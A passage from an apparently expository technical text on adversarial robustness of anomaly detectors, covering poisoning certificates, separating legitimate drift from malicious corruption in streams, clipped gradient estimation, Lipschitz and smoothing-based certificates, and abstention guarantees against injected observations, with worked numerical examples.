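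The false-alarm cap is an active defence that requires the team to measure the false-alarm rate. The experiment measured it on a separate set of requests known to be normal. For a live system, Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough for a reliable estimate. Without labels, a rise in alarms could also come from real anomalies.

Other detectors do not have such simple formulas. Bhargava's doctoral dissertation, *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, estimates the expected minimum number of poisoned points needed to defeat three of them, the one-class SVM and two density-based methods (DBSCAN and the local outlier factor). Bhargava compared these estimates with the numbers needed on standard datasets. Such estimates help a team judge its risk, but an attacker may succeed with fewer points than expected. Bhargava also found that a defence could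 recognize an attack from the drift it caused, but using the defence made the detector less accurate.

### Certificates against poisoning

A poisoning certificate is a proof that no permitted change to the training data could alter a particular decision. Counting provides a certificate for a calibrated threshold when the scoring model is fixed. Suppose a team has 999 calibration scores, and an attacker may have replaced up to k of them. Let c be the number of calibration scores at or above the score of a new observation. The clean data would have given a count between c − k and c + k.

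At α = 1%, the detector flags the observation if c is at most 9. If c is 1, the clean data would also have produced an alarm, provided the number of bad scores, k, is at most 8. If c is 30, the clean data would not have produced an alarm even if k is 20. With k = 20, counts from 10 to 29 are uncertain because the attacker may have suppressed an alarm that the clean data would have produced.

A team that fears 20 bad scores can therefore flag every observation with a count of at most 29. This catches everything the clean threshold would have caught, even if the bad scores are extreme. It also raises the false-alarm rate to 3% if nobody has tampered with the data, or 5% if the attacker has replaced the 20 highest scores with low ones.

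Certificates for a trained model are much harder to compute, because changing one training point can affect every later step of training. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) addresses this problem for standard training procedures. Mixed-integer programming is a form of optimization in which some variables must be whole numbers, so it can represent both continuous model parameters and discrete choices, such as which points an attacker changes. The solver searches all permitted attacks at once.

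The resulting certificates are sound, meaning that a certified decision is safe from every permitted attack, and complete, meaning that if the method cannot certify a decision, some permitted attack can change it. An earlier method for graph neural networks had both properties only for an approximation that becomes exact when the network is infinitely wide. The new method covers a broad class of poisoning attacks but is not specific to anomaly detection. The time needed to solve such programs can grow exponentially with the number of whole-number variables, which makes exact certificates difficult to compute for large models.

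An attacker can watch a detector learn and choose each new point accordingly, as in the attack on the running mean. A certificate for a fixed training set does not cover this adaptive poisoning. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) develops certificates that do, and their proofs have to cover the attacker's responses as well as the data.

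## Legitimate drift and malicious corruption in the same stream

A detector that keeps learning needs a rule for how much weight to give new data. If normal behaviour drifts, the detector must forget old observations, because they describe conditions that no longer exist. But forgetting gives every recent observation more weight, including an attacker's. For example, 1,000 malicious observations among the latest 10,000 carry 0.1% of the weight in a mean over the latest million observations, but 10% in a mean over only the latest 10,000.

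Learning only from unflagged observations, as the centroid detector does, limits an attacker but can also prevent the detector from adapting to legitimate drift. *FITNESS* (Sankararaman, Narayanaswamy and colleagues, 2022) studies a detector that averages all the observations it has not flagged and never forgets any. It proves that the detector's total error can grow in proportion to the length of the stream even without an attack, because after a large enough legitimate change the detector flags all the new data and so never learns from them.

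### One stream with two explanations

Suppose a noiseless sensor reports 0 for a long time and then 3 for its last 1,000 readings. The machine's normal level may have moved to 3, or it may still be 0 and an attacker has replaced the last 1,000 readings. The detector receives the same data in both cases, so it behaves the same way. If it flags k of the last 1,000 readings, it raises k false alarms under legitimate drift and misses 1,000 − k malicious readings under attack. It therefore makes at least 500 errors in one of the two cases.

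Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy (2023), in *Online robust non-stationary estimation*, make this argument about estimates of the normal level. Any estimate's distances from 0 and from 3 add up to at least 3, so over 1,000 readings the total error is at least 1,500 under one of the two explanations. For a shift of size R that lasts Λ readings, this lower bound is RΛ/2. Neither a longer history before the shift nor knowing that these are the only two possibilities reduces it.

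### What can break the tie

One remedy is to cap the number of corrupted observations. If a bank allows each account ten payments a day and criminals control at most 20 accounts, they can send at most 200 payments a day. A new pattern with 201 payments in a day must include at least one genuine payment. With 200 or fewer, the bank cannot tell legitimate drift from malicious corruption. The cap also fails if criminals can easily open more accounts.

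A cap on the speed of drift rules out sudden legitimate changes. If a detector assumes that the normal level can move by at most 0.001 per reading, it will treat a jump of 3 as an attack, even when a software update caused it. An attacker who controls the readings can still move them by 3 within the cap by spreading the change over 3,000 readings, which takes about 43 minutes at 100,000 readings a day.

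Trusted labels can distinguish drift from corruption without either cap. In the sensor example, one truthful label on any of the last 1,000 readings is enough. If only 5% of new observations are malicious, a person who checks 59 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one that is malicious.

If the attacker can also falsify labels, the team needs a way to test them. Wang and colleagues study thresholds that adapt to reports of whether each score exceeded them. If each report is false with probability p, their bound allows the long-run error rate to miss its target by about 2p. Their remedy includes occasional probes, which set the threshold above or below every possible score. Because the correct report is then known, the method can estimate how often reports are false and correct for it. An attacker who recognizes the probes could report truthfully only on those. The guarantees exclude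 this by assuming that false reports occur independently or that reports rarely switch between true and false.

A separate trusted source can also distinguish legitimate drift from malicious corruption. For example, a log of software releases that the attacker cannot edit shows whether the team expected a change. But an attacker who can read the log may wait for a real release and shift the data at the same time.

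### A sliding mean under drift and attack

Suppose readings have a standard deviation of 1 and their mean rises by 0.001 per reading. If the detector estimates the mean by averaging the latest w readings, noise contributes an error of about 1/√w. The readings in the window are on average about w/2 steps old, so the estimate also lags the true mean by about 0.0005w. The sum of these errors is smallest at w = 100, where noise contributes 0.1 and lag 0.05.

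Now an attacker corrupts five readings in the window, and the detector clips each to size 3. Each can shift the average by at most 3/w, so together they can shift it by at most 0.15 when w = 100.

| Window | Noise | Lag | Five corrupted readings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.200 | 0.013 | 0.600 | 0.813 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.150 | 0.300 |
| 210 | 0.069 | 0.105 | 0.071 | 0.245 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.500 | 0.015 | 0.547 |

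A window of 1,000 nearly removes the effect of the attack but lags by 0.5. As in the earlier Gaussian example, an error of that size raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 3.4%. The best window for five corrupted readings is about 210, but choosing it requires knowing both the drift speed and the number of corrupted readings.

A longer window dilutes a fixed number of corrupted readings but not a fixed share. If the attacker supplies 5% of all readings, the window of 1,000 contains 50 of them and the shift is again 0.15. The total damage from one corrupted reading does not depend on the window's length w, because the reading shifts w successive estimates by 3/w each. A short window concentrates this damage in fewer estimates, which suits an attacker who needs the detector to fail only briefly.

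More robust averaging methods also have limits. *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (2026) shows that estimating a mean from N readings, k of them corrupted, can be at least as hard as estimating it from N − 2k clean ones. With 40 corrupted readings in a window of 100, the noise error is about 0.22, the same as with 20 clean readings. An attacker would have to corrupt 400 readings to reach the same fraction in a window of 1,000.

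Without an attack, the best window for a drift of v per reading is v^(−2/3) readings, and the error is 1.5v^(1/3). Over T readings with total drift Φ = vT, the total error is 1.5 · T^(2/3)Φ^(1/3). Sankararaman and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order for any method, with drift measured in total variation distance.

### Clipped gradient steps

The 2023 method of Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy replaces the window with small steps. Let L(x, θ) be the anomaly score of observation x under a model with parameters θ. After each observation, the method updates

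θₜ = Π(θₜ₋₁ − η · clip(∇L(xₜ, θₜ₋₁), λ))

where clip(g, λ) shortens the gradient g to length λ if it is longer, and Π returns the result to a permitted set of diameter D. For estimating a mean, L is half the squared distance between x and θ. The estimate then moves a fraction η of the way towards each reading, but never by more than ηλ. With η = 0.01 and λ = 3, a false reading of 1,000 moves an estimate of 0 by 0.03 instead of 10.

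The target θₜ* is the parameter value with the lowest expected loss on clean data at time t. Regret is the sum of the distances between θₜ and θₜ*, a form of dynamic regret. Φ is the total distance that the target moves, and Λ is the number of corrupted observations. The attacker sees the data and estimates so far and chooses when and how to corrupt. Earlier work assumed a weaker attacker, with corruption occurring at random times.

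The step size is η = 1/(mT^α), where m is the minimum curvature of the expected loss and α is between 0 and 1. If gradients have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the regret is with high probability at most of order

ΦT^α + √(ΦT^(1+α)) + T^(1−α/2) + Λ√(λD) · T^(α/2)

apart from logarithms and factors that depend on the noise and curvature. The proof follows the squared distance to the target, which shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηm at each step. Any disturbance therefore lingers for about 1/(ηm) steps, or T^α. The first two terms come from drift, the third from noise and the last from corruption.

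The next table gives the average error per observation for T = 1 million, Φ = 1 and Λ = 1,000, with all other factors set to 1.

| α | Step size | Drift | Noise | Corruption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 1/2 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 2/3 | 0.0001 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.000001 | 2.0 | 0.001 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

Smaller steps make the corruption term larger. Each corrupted observation moves the estimate less, but its effect lasts longer. For a simple mean, these two changes cancel, and a direct calculation bounds the total damage by Λ(2λ + D) for any step size up to 1. The theorem's bound, which grows with T, is therefore looser than necessary in this case.

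The clipping level λ must be high enough to avoid clipping clean observations even when the estimate is far from the target. For a million Gaussian readings with standard deviation 1 and means in a range of length 10, a level of about 16 is high enough with 99% probability, but the constant in the proof requires more than 350. The theorem therefore does not cover the level of 3 used in the sliding-mean example.

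### Heavy tails and the choice of step size

If the data have only a finite variance σ², the method sometimes also clips normal observations, which biases the average step by up to 4σ²/λ. With σ = 1, raising λ from 20 to 200 lowers this limit from 0.2 to 0.02, but makes the step caused by an extreme false reading ten times as large. Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy let λ grow in proportion to T^(α/3), which makes the noise term in their main theorem of order T^(1−α/3) and the corruption term of order ΛT^(3α/2). At α = ½, the bound on the corruption term is useful only if Λ is well below T^(1/4), which is about 32 for a million observations.

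The formal version of this theorem in the appendix has a drift term of order T^(1/2+α)√Φ, which is larger than the one in the main text. At α = ½ this term is of order T√Φ, so the bound does not show that the average error shrinks unless the total drift Φ goes to zero. A smaller α avoids this problem if drift is slow enough.

The method requires the curvature m, a bound on the expected gradient, and the permitted set. The version for lighter tails also requires a bound on the noise. If the stream length T is unknown, the method can start with a guess and restart with double that value whenever the stream outgrows it, which weakens the guarantee by logarithmic factors. The method doesn't require Φ or Λ, but the best α depends on both. Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy leave open whether an algorithm can set α optimally without being given the drift, corruption and noise.

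They also prove two limits. In the first, the true level moves by D for the last Λ readings, but the attacker replaces them with readings at the old level. The stream then looks the same as one without any change, so no method can guarantee a total error below ΛD/4. This is why the permitted set must be bounded. The second limit applies to the step size 1/(t + 1), a standard choice for stationary data. If the target moves by 1/t at time t, which adds up to only about 14 over a million observations, the estimate still stays about 1 behind throughout, because its steps shrink as fast as the target slows down.

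In simulations with 10,000 observations, 256 dimensions and heavy-tailed noise, larger steps worked better as drift or corruption increased. The corruption followed a fixed schedule, so these tests did not include an attacker who reacts to the estimates. Another test streamed handwritten digits in order from 0 to 9, slowly rotating the images, with other digits inserted as anomalies 5% of the time. An autoencoder trained with clipped steps detected anomalies best when α was about 0.5. The theorem does not cover autoencoders because their loss is not convex.

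### From estimation error to alarms

A bound on estimation error limits false alarms only under further assumptions. Suppose normal scores are Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and the threshold is 2.326 above the estimated mean. Their density never exceeds 0.4, so an error of e in the mean changes the false-alarm rate by at most 0.4e. An average error of 0.1 therefore adds at most four percentage points to the average false-alarm rate. The same limit applies to the miss rate if anomaly scores are Gaussian with the same standard deviation and their mean is a fixed distance above the normal mean.

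An average error of 0.1 can also come from an error of 5 on 2,000 of 100,000 observations and no error on the rest. If the estimate is 5 too high for those 2,000 observations, the detector misses nearly every anomaly for about half an hour. The theorem also doesn't limit misses when malicious inputs resemble normal ones.

### A window that sets its own length

FITNESS, a 2022 method, extends a window backwards from each new observation while the window's mean stays close to that observation, and uses this mean as its estimate. The window grows on stable data and shrinks after a jump. For Gaussian data of known variance, FITNESS achieves regret of order √T without drift or corruption, and of order T^(2/3)Φ^(1/3) under steady drift. It does not require Φ as an input.

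With T^a large corruptions and no drift, FITNESS has regret of order T^((1+a)/2), excluding the corrupted observations. When an extreme outlier is isolated, the estimate lies halfway between it and the previous reading, which halves the outlier's score. A general theorem covers drift and corruption together, but its bound depends on how long each window can grow before either disturbs its mean. Sankararaman and colleagues give explicit rates only for each problem separately. A more general version of FITNESS, which has no such guarantee, had the best average precision among online methods in four of five tests.

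### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work gives sharper limits but still relies on assumptions about the attacker. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a stream whose normal mean changes once, while each reading is independently contaminated with probability at most ε. If the change is too small relative to ε, contamination can hide it completely. Any detector with at most an α chance of ever raising a false alarm then has at least a 1 − α chance of never detecting the change. At ε = 5%, contamination can hide a change between the two Gaussians from the previous section, whose means are 0.132 apart.

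For moderately larger changes, the detector's delay is of the same order as without contamination, up to logarithmic factors. The independence assumption helps distinguish contamination from a real change. At ε = 5%, the probability that five readings in a row are all contaminated is about three in ten million, so five extreme readings are strong evidence of a real change. But an attacker who chooses the timing can send five in a row. The detector also requires a limit on ε, below 9%, and knowledge of how heavy the tails are.

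*Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization* (Zhang and Cutkosky, 2025) removes the need for a bounded decision set. Its algorithm's regret against a fixed comparator u is of order ‖u‖G(√T + k), where G is a known limit on the size of the true gradients and k measures total corruption. This bound grows with the comparator's distance from the origin, and it does not cover drift because the comparator is fixed.

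Related results concern bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees only that action's reward. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) allows rewards to change arbitrarily and an attacker to falsify them, but the learner must know the attacker's total budget. According to *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026), an upper limit on the budget is enough in its setting, where the underlying reward model is fixed. If the learner knows no such limit and the attacker sees the learner's actions, no algorithm can in general keep the same rate for every budget.

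## Guarantees when an adversary chooses the test inputs

In an evasion attack, an attacker alters an anomaly so that the detector accepts it. Certificates and abstention guarantees limit evasion, but false-alarm bounds do not. A certificate proves that no change below a stated size can alter the detector's decision on a particular input. Abstention guarantees hold for changes of any size, but they let the detector decline to decide, and they require a prediction task with labels.

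### Certificates from a limited slope

Suppose that changing an input x by δ changes its anomaly score s by at most L times the size of the change:

|s(x + δ) − s(x)| ≤ L‖δ‖

An anomaly score is L-Lipschitz if changing the input by δ changes the score by at most L‖δ‖. If x scores m above the threshold, the altered input x + δ scores at least m − L‖δ‖ above it, so the detector still flags it whenever ‖δ‖ is below m/L. For example, an input that scores 0.6 above the threshold stays flagged for any change smaller than 0.6 if L = 1, or smaller than 0.3 if L = 2. The proof makes no assumption about what the attacker knows, so it also covers white-box attackers.

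In use, the team sees only the altered input, but the same bound limits how far the original input's score could have been from the score it sees. If L = 1 and an unflagged input scores 0.6 below the threshold, no input within 0.6 of it would have raised an alarm. To guard against changes of up to r, the team can therefore lower its threshold by Lr. It then catches every anomaly that the original threshold would have caught without an attack, but it also raises more false alarms. The next table applies this to the earlier Gaussian example with means 0 and 3, taking L = 1.

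| Largest change | Worst-case miss rate at threshold 2.326 | Threshold that keeps misses at 25% | False-alarm rate at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 2.326 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 1.826 | 3.4% |
| 1 | 63% | 1.326 | 9.2% |
| 2 | 91% | 0.326 | 37% |

Certificates do not help with the 25% of anomalies that the detector misses without any attack.

### One-class networks with slope 1

Ordinary neural networks can have very steep slopes. In *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023) trained a conventional network on five two-dimensional toy datasets. The lower bounds on its maximum slope ranged from 27 to 1,421, depending on the dataset. At a slope of 1,421, a margin of 100 would certify only input changes of up to 0.07.

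Their own network has a slope of at most 1 by construction, because none of its layers can increase the distance between two inputs. Each layer multiplies its input by an orthogonal matrix, which preserves distances, and then sorts the results within small groups, which cannot increase distances.

The network learns the signed distance from an input to the edge of the region that normal data occupy. This distance is positive inside the region and negative outside, so here a higher score means a more normal input. Because the training data contain no anomalies, the method scatters artificial ones through a box around the data and moves them towards the current boundary. Béthune and colleagues prove that the best network recovers the signed distance, up to a small constant, if the artificial points fill the space outside the normal region except for a narrow gap. The certificate does not rely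 on this result, because even a badly trained network has a slope of at most 1, though its margins may be tiny or on the wrong side.

They also certify AUROC. If an attacker can change every input by up to ε, the gap between a normal input's score and an anomaly's score can shrink by up to 2ε. The certified AUROC is therefore the probability that the normal input's score exceeds the anomaly's by more than 2ε. In the next table, each class in turn is treated as normal and the other nine as anomalies. MNIST contains handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs. The radius is the Euclidean length of the change, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

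| Radius | Certified AUROC, MNIST | Certified AUROC, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.5% | 57.4% |
| 8/255 (0.03) | 93.2% | 53.1% |
| 16/255 (0.06) | 89.9% | 48.8% |
| 36/255 (0.14) | 78.4% | 38.4% |
| 72/255 (0.28) | 57.5% | 22.5% |

These changes are small. Altering all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.01 is enough to reach the largest radius. The certified figures are also averages over classes with very different results. At the largest radius, the figure is 96.2% when the normal class is the digit 1 and 14.1% when it is the digit 2. On CIFAR-10, the detector is close to chance even without an attack. When Béthune and colleagues trained it on cats and tested it on dogs, its AUROC barely exceeded 55%. They note that Euclidean distance between pixels is known to be a limited measure of similarity.

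*Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines a Lipschitz anomaly score with high accuracy on tabular data. A network f learns to map each normal observation z to −z, and the anomaly score is the length of f(z) + z. On 47 benchmark datasets, the method ranked first among 45 methods on both accuracy measures. If f has slope at most K, the score has slope at most K + 1, by the triangle inequality. A useful certificate therefore needs a small K, but the training objective does not limit K.

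Randomized smoothing gives certificates without a special architecture. In its standard form, the detector adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an input and takes a majority vote. If a share p of the copies raise an alarm, no change shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) can overturn the vote, where Φ is the Gaussian distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, this limit is 0.58. The detector estimates p by sampling, so the certificate holds only with high probability. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) adds a diffusion model that removes the noise before the image reaches the detector. Averaged over all the paper's detection measures, this improved on earlier methods by about 13% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

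### Certified limits on a classifier's confidence

Many detectors reuse an existing classifier and flag inputs on which its confidence, the probability it gives to its top class, is low. An attacker tries to alter an outlier so that the confidence rises. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) computes an upper limit on the confidence that holds for any alteration of a given outlier that changes each pixel by at most ε.

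Their technique, interval bound propagation, computes a range for each value in the network. For example, if x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, then 2x₁ − 3x₂ lies between −0.1 and 0.9. The usual activation function replaces negative values with zero, so the range becomes 0 to 0.9. The final range always contains the true output, but it can be far too wide, because the method treats a neuron's inputs as if they could vary independently. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore train the classifier to keep the range's upper limit low around images from a large general collection.

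The table compares three AUROC figures on outliers that the classifier had not seen in training. The attacks change only the outliers.

| Normal data and ε | Outliers | No attack | Strongest attack tried | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Pictures of clothing | 100.0% | 96.5% | 78.0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Handwritten letters | 99.0% | 53.8% | 3.3% |
| House numbers (SVHN), 0.03 | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
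| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | CIFAR-100 | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |

The true worst case lies between the last two columns. For house numbers, the two are so close that the worst case is known almost exactly. For handwritten letters, the range is 3.3% to 53.8%, so the certificate is practically worthless there. The CIFAR-10 row comes from a version that enforces the limit on only the easiest 80% of training outliers. Enforcing it on all of them raised the guaranteed AUROC to 54.2% but cut the AUROC without an attack to 70.0%. A standard method without certificates scored 92.4% on the same task without an attack and 11.0% under attack.

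Interval bounds become loose in deep networks, which restricts the classifier. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoid this by certifying a separate, smaller network that estimates the probability q that an input belongs to the normal data. If the classifier gives class y the probability c and there are K classes, the combined model gives it

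q · c + (1 − q)/K

Since c is at most 1, the confidence cannot exceed 1/K + (1 − 1/K) · q_max, where q_max is the certified upper limit on q over all permitted changes. With ten classes and q_max = 0.2, the limit is 28%, even if the attacker completely fools the classifier. The classifier can therefore be any network, with almost no loss of accuracy. Neither method certifies normal images, so an attacker could still alter them to cause false alarms.

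### Why strong claims of detection deserve suspicion

Other defences try to detect inputs that an attacker has altered to make a classifier choose the wrong class. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a robust detector for attacks at distance ε yields a similarly robust classifier for attacks at distance ε/2. The classifier needs no more training data than the detector, but it is computationally inefficient.

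Here a detector is robust on an input x if it accepts x and classifies it correctly, and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within ε of x. The new classifier receives an input x′ within ε/2 of some unknown original x. It searches the points within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the class the detector gives that point. The search always succeeds, because x itself is such a point. Any accepted point it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector must have classified it correctly.

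The search is infeasible in practice. A small colour image has 3,072 pixel values, and even two options for each would give about 10⁹²⁵ candidates. But the theorem can still be used to check published results. If a team reports that its detector is robust on 90% of images at some distance, its claim implies that a classifier trained on the same data can be robust on at least 90% at half that distance. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published defences. For 12 of them, the claims implied a classifier far more robust than any known one. That would be a major advance in robust classification, so the evaluations more likely used attacks that were too weak.

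The reduction applies only to inputs that have a correct class, so it does not rule out certificates for one-class detectors or for the altered outliers that Bitterwolf and colleagues study, which belong to none of the classifier's classes.

### Abstaining on an arbitrary test set

All the certificates so far hold only within some radius. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a guarantee without this limit. The learner receives n labelled training observations from a distribution P and a set of unlabelled test observations, which an attacker with unlimited computing power may have chosen after seeing everything else. It must label or reject each test observation. The guarantee bounds both the share of the test set that the learner mislabels and the probability that it rejects a new observation from P.

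The main assumption is that some rule in a known class H labels every observation correctly, including the attacker's. If d is the VC dimension of H, both quantities can be of order √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors.

A simplified version of the algorithm shows where this rate comes from. The learner picks a rule h that labels all the training data correctly. It then looks for another rule c that also labels the training data correctly but disagrees with h on unrejected inputs making up more than a fraction ε of the test set. If it finds one, it rejects every input on which c and h disagree and searches again.

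The true rule also labels the training data correctly, so it is always a candidate for c. When the search ends, h and the true rule therefore disagree on accepted observations that make up at most a share ε of the test set. This limits the errors for any test set. Let η be the highest error rate under P of any rule in H that fits the training data. Two such rules can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the test set, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, and the learner rejects a new observation from P with probability at most η(1 + 1/ε). Choosing ε = √η makes both limits roughly √η.

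With d = 10 and n = 100,000, a classical bound gives η of about 0.33% with 95% confidence. The learner then mislabels at most 5.7% of the test set and rejects at most about 6% of normal observations. Without an attacker, the error rate would be at most 0.33% and the learner would not need to reject any observations.

An error limit of 5.7% gives no protection against rare attacks. In the earlier example, with 50 anomalies among 100,050 observations a day, this limit would allow about 5,700 errors, so the learner could miss every anomaly. The guarantee is more useful when attacks make up much of the test set. The learner also needs the whole test set before it labels anything, which suits a nightly review of transactions but not a decision on each payment as it arrives.

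### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

Finding the rules h and c can take too long even for simple classes. Adam Klivans and colleagues therefore introduced testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning), in which the learner either rejects the entire test set or outputs a rule with low error on it. If the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, the learner must accept with high probability.

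A learner that rejects individual observations can also make this coarser decision. In the example, it could reject the batch if it would reject clearly more than 6% of the observations, and otherwise label everything. Its error on an accepted batch would be at most about 12%, counting every observation it would have rejected as an error. It is less obvious that a learner that judges whole batches can also reject individual observations, because one verdict on a batch does not show which observations caused it. Nevertheless, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) note in the survey of related work in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* that the two models are equivalent if nothing is assumed about the distributions.

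Efficient algorithms need additional information or assumptions. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) lets the learner ask, before it sees the test set, for the label of any point that the training distribution can produce. When the rules are halfspaces, which split the space with a flat boundary, this is enough for an efficient algorithm that rejects individual observations. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) instead assumes that the training distribution is hypercontractive, which roughly means that polynomials of the data do not have very heavy tails. The running time of its algorithm is polynomial in (d + 1)^ℓ, where d is now the number of features and ℓ is the degree of the polynomials needed to approximate the rules closely. For 100 features and ℓ = 4, (d + 1)^ℓ is about 100 million.

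### Injected observations in a stream

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) removes the need to see the test set in advance. In each round, an attacker decides whether to inject an observation of its choice. If it doesn't, the observation is a fresh draw from the distribution of normal data. The attacker must decide before seeing this draw. The learner predicts a label of 0 or 1, or abstains, and then receives the correct label. It never finds out which observations the attacker injected.

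The learner is penalized for every wrong prediction, but it is penalized for abstaining only if the observation was a normal draw rather than one the attacker injected. Abstaining on injected observations therefore adds no penalty, however many there are. As in the work of Goldwasser and colleagues, some rule in a known class labels every observation correctly, so the attacker can choose inputs but cannot falsify their labels.

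Thresholds on a line show how much abstention helps. Without abstention, the halving strategy from the section on regret makes any learner wrong half the time. A learner that abstains whenever the labels so far leave the answer open never makes a mistake. It abstains only between the highest reading labelled 0 and the lowest labelled 1. The nth normal draw can lie in this gap only if it is closer to the true threshold than every earlier normal draw on its side. Because the draws are exchangeable, this has probability at most 2/n. Injected observations can only narrow the gap, so the bound still holds when an adversary adds them. Over 100,000 observations, the learner therefore abstains on at most about 24 normal draws on average.

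A learner that must never be wrong abstains too often on richer classes. For example, if label 1 applies inside an unknown interval and the learner has seen only 0s, any new reading might lie in that interval, so the learner abstains every time. Goel and colleagues suggest predicting 0 between two readings labelled 0, predicting 1 between two labelled 1, and abstaining otherwise. Each mistake then reveals an interval or gap the learner did not know about. For k intervals, the learner makes at most k mistakes, and its abstentions on normal draws grow only like k log T over T observations.

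For a general class of VC dimension d, Goel and colleagues prove bounds of d² log T mistakes and 6d abstentions on normal draws, provided the learner knows the distribution of those draws. Heinzler's *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) corrected inaccuracies in their arguments and extended the model to thresholds with random label errors. In November 2026, Blanchard and colleagues proved Goel and colleagues' conjecture that d² could be reduced to d.

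The new proof tracks how much uncertainty remains. The rules that fit the labels so far "shatter" a set of observations if they can still label it in every possible way. Let ρₖ be the probability that they shatter k fresh normal draws, and define

Θ = Σₖ βᵏρₖ

where the sum runs from k = 0 to d and β is a setting. For each new observation, the learner computes what Θ would become under either label. It abstains if both values exceed three quarters of the current Θ, and otherwise predicts the label with the higher value. A mistake therefore cuts Θ by at least a quarter. Since Θ starts at no more than (1 + β)ᵈ and never falls below 1, the number of mistakes is at most d · ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3). An abstention requires an observation that extends unusually many shattered sets, and a normal draw does so with probability at most 2/β.

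With d = 10, T = 1 million and β = T, the bounds are 480 mistakes and two abstentions, compared with 1,382 mistakes and 60 abstentions from the formulas of Goel and colleagues. At the earlier example's anomaly rate, a million observations contain about 500 attacks, so the learner could still mislabel nearly all of them. But the bound on mistakes grows very slowly with T. Over 100 million observations with about 50,000 attacks, setting β = T gives at most 640 mistakes, so the learner labels correctly or abstains on nearly 99% of the attacks.

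### When the normal distribution is unknown

A team rarely knows the normal distribution exactly, and it cannot reliably estimate ρₖ from the stream because an attacker can inject many copies of one labelled observation, making the remaining uncertainty look smaller than it is. Goel and colleagues found methods with errors of order √(T log T) for classes of VC dimension 1 and for axis-aligned rectangles, and left the general case open.

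Two papers from 2026 answer most of this question. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension d, with mistakes and abstentions both of order T^(3/4), apart from factors that depend on d and log T. This guarantee covers oblivious attackers, who fix all their injections in advance. Blanchard and colleagues reduced the total of mistakes and abstentions to order √(dT) and proved that no method can achieve a lower order. Their learner counts shattered sets in the observed data without dividing by the number of observations, so injected copies cannot lower the count.

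An example shows where the √T comes from. Suppose a million observations arrive in 1,000 blocks of 1,000, and only one block contains normal data, but the learner cannot tell which. The attacker can arrange the blocks so that any prediction on a new kind of observation has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. An abstention has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling in the normal block, where it counts as an error. Either way, each such observation adds about 1/1,000 to the expected number of errors, so a million of them add about 1,000, which is √T.

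The next table uses d = 10 and T = 1 million. The last row is for a simpler version of the new method, whose guarantee has explicit constants but is weaker by a factor of log T.

| Setting | Mistakes, at most | Expected abstentions on normal draws, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution known, Goel and colleagues | 1,382 | 60 |
| Distribution known, Blanchard and colleagues | 480 | 2 |
| Distribution unknown, oblivious attacker, β = 0.01 | 33,400 | 29,700 |

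The matching lower bound has a constant of 1/1,024, so for these values it proves only that some attacker can force about three errors. The two bounds grow at the same rate, but at this length they differ by a factor of about 20,000.

Real attackers adapt to what the detector does. The bound on mistakes still holds against them as long as the labels are correct. The bound on abstentions requires an oblivious attacker, one that does not react to the detector, so an adaptive attacker might make the learner abstain on too many normal observations. Blanchard and colleagues also bound abstentions against adaptive attackers for some structured classes, including linear classifiers, where the bound contains the fifth power of the number of features. Whether this is possible for every class of finite VC dimension remains open.

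Legitimate drift has a similar effect. The theorems assume a fixed normal distribution, or at least exchangeable normal data. If normal behaviour changes, the limit on mistakes still holds as long as the same rule labels both old and new data correctly. But the new normal data count as injected observations in this model, so the learner may abstain on them without breaking any guarantee.

### One attack under both guarantees

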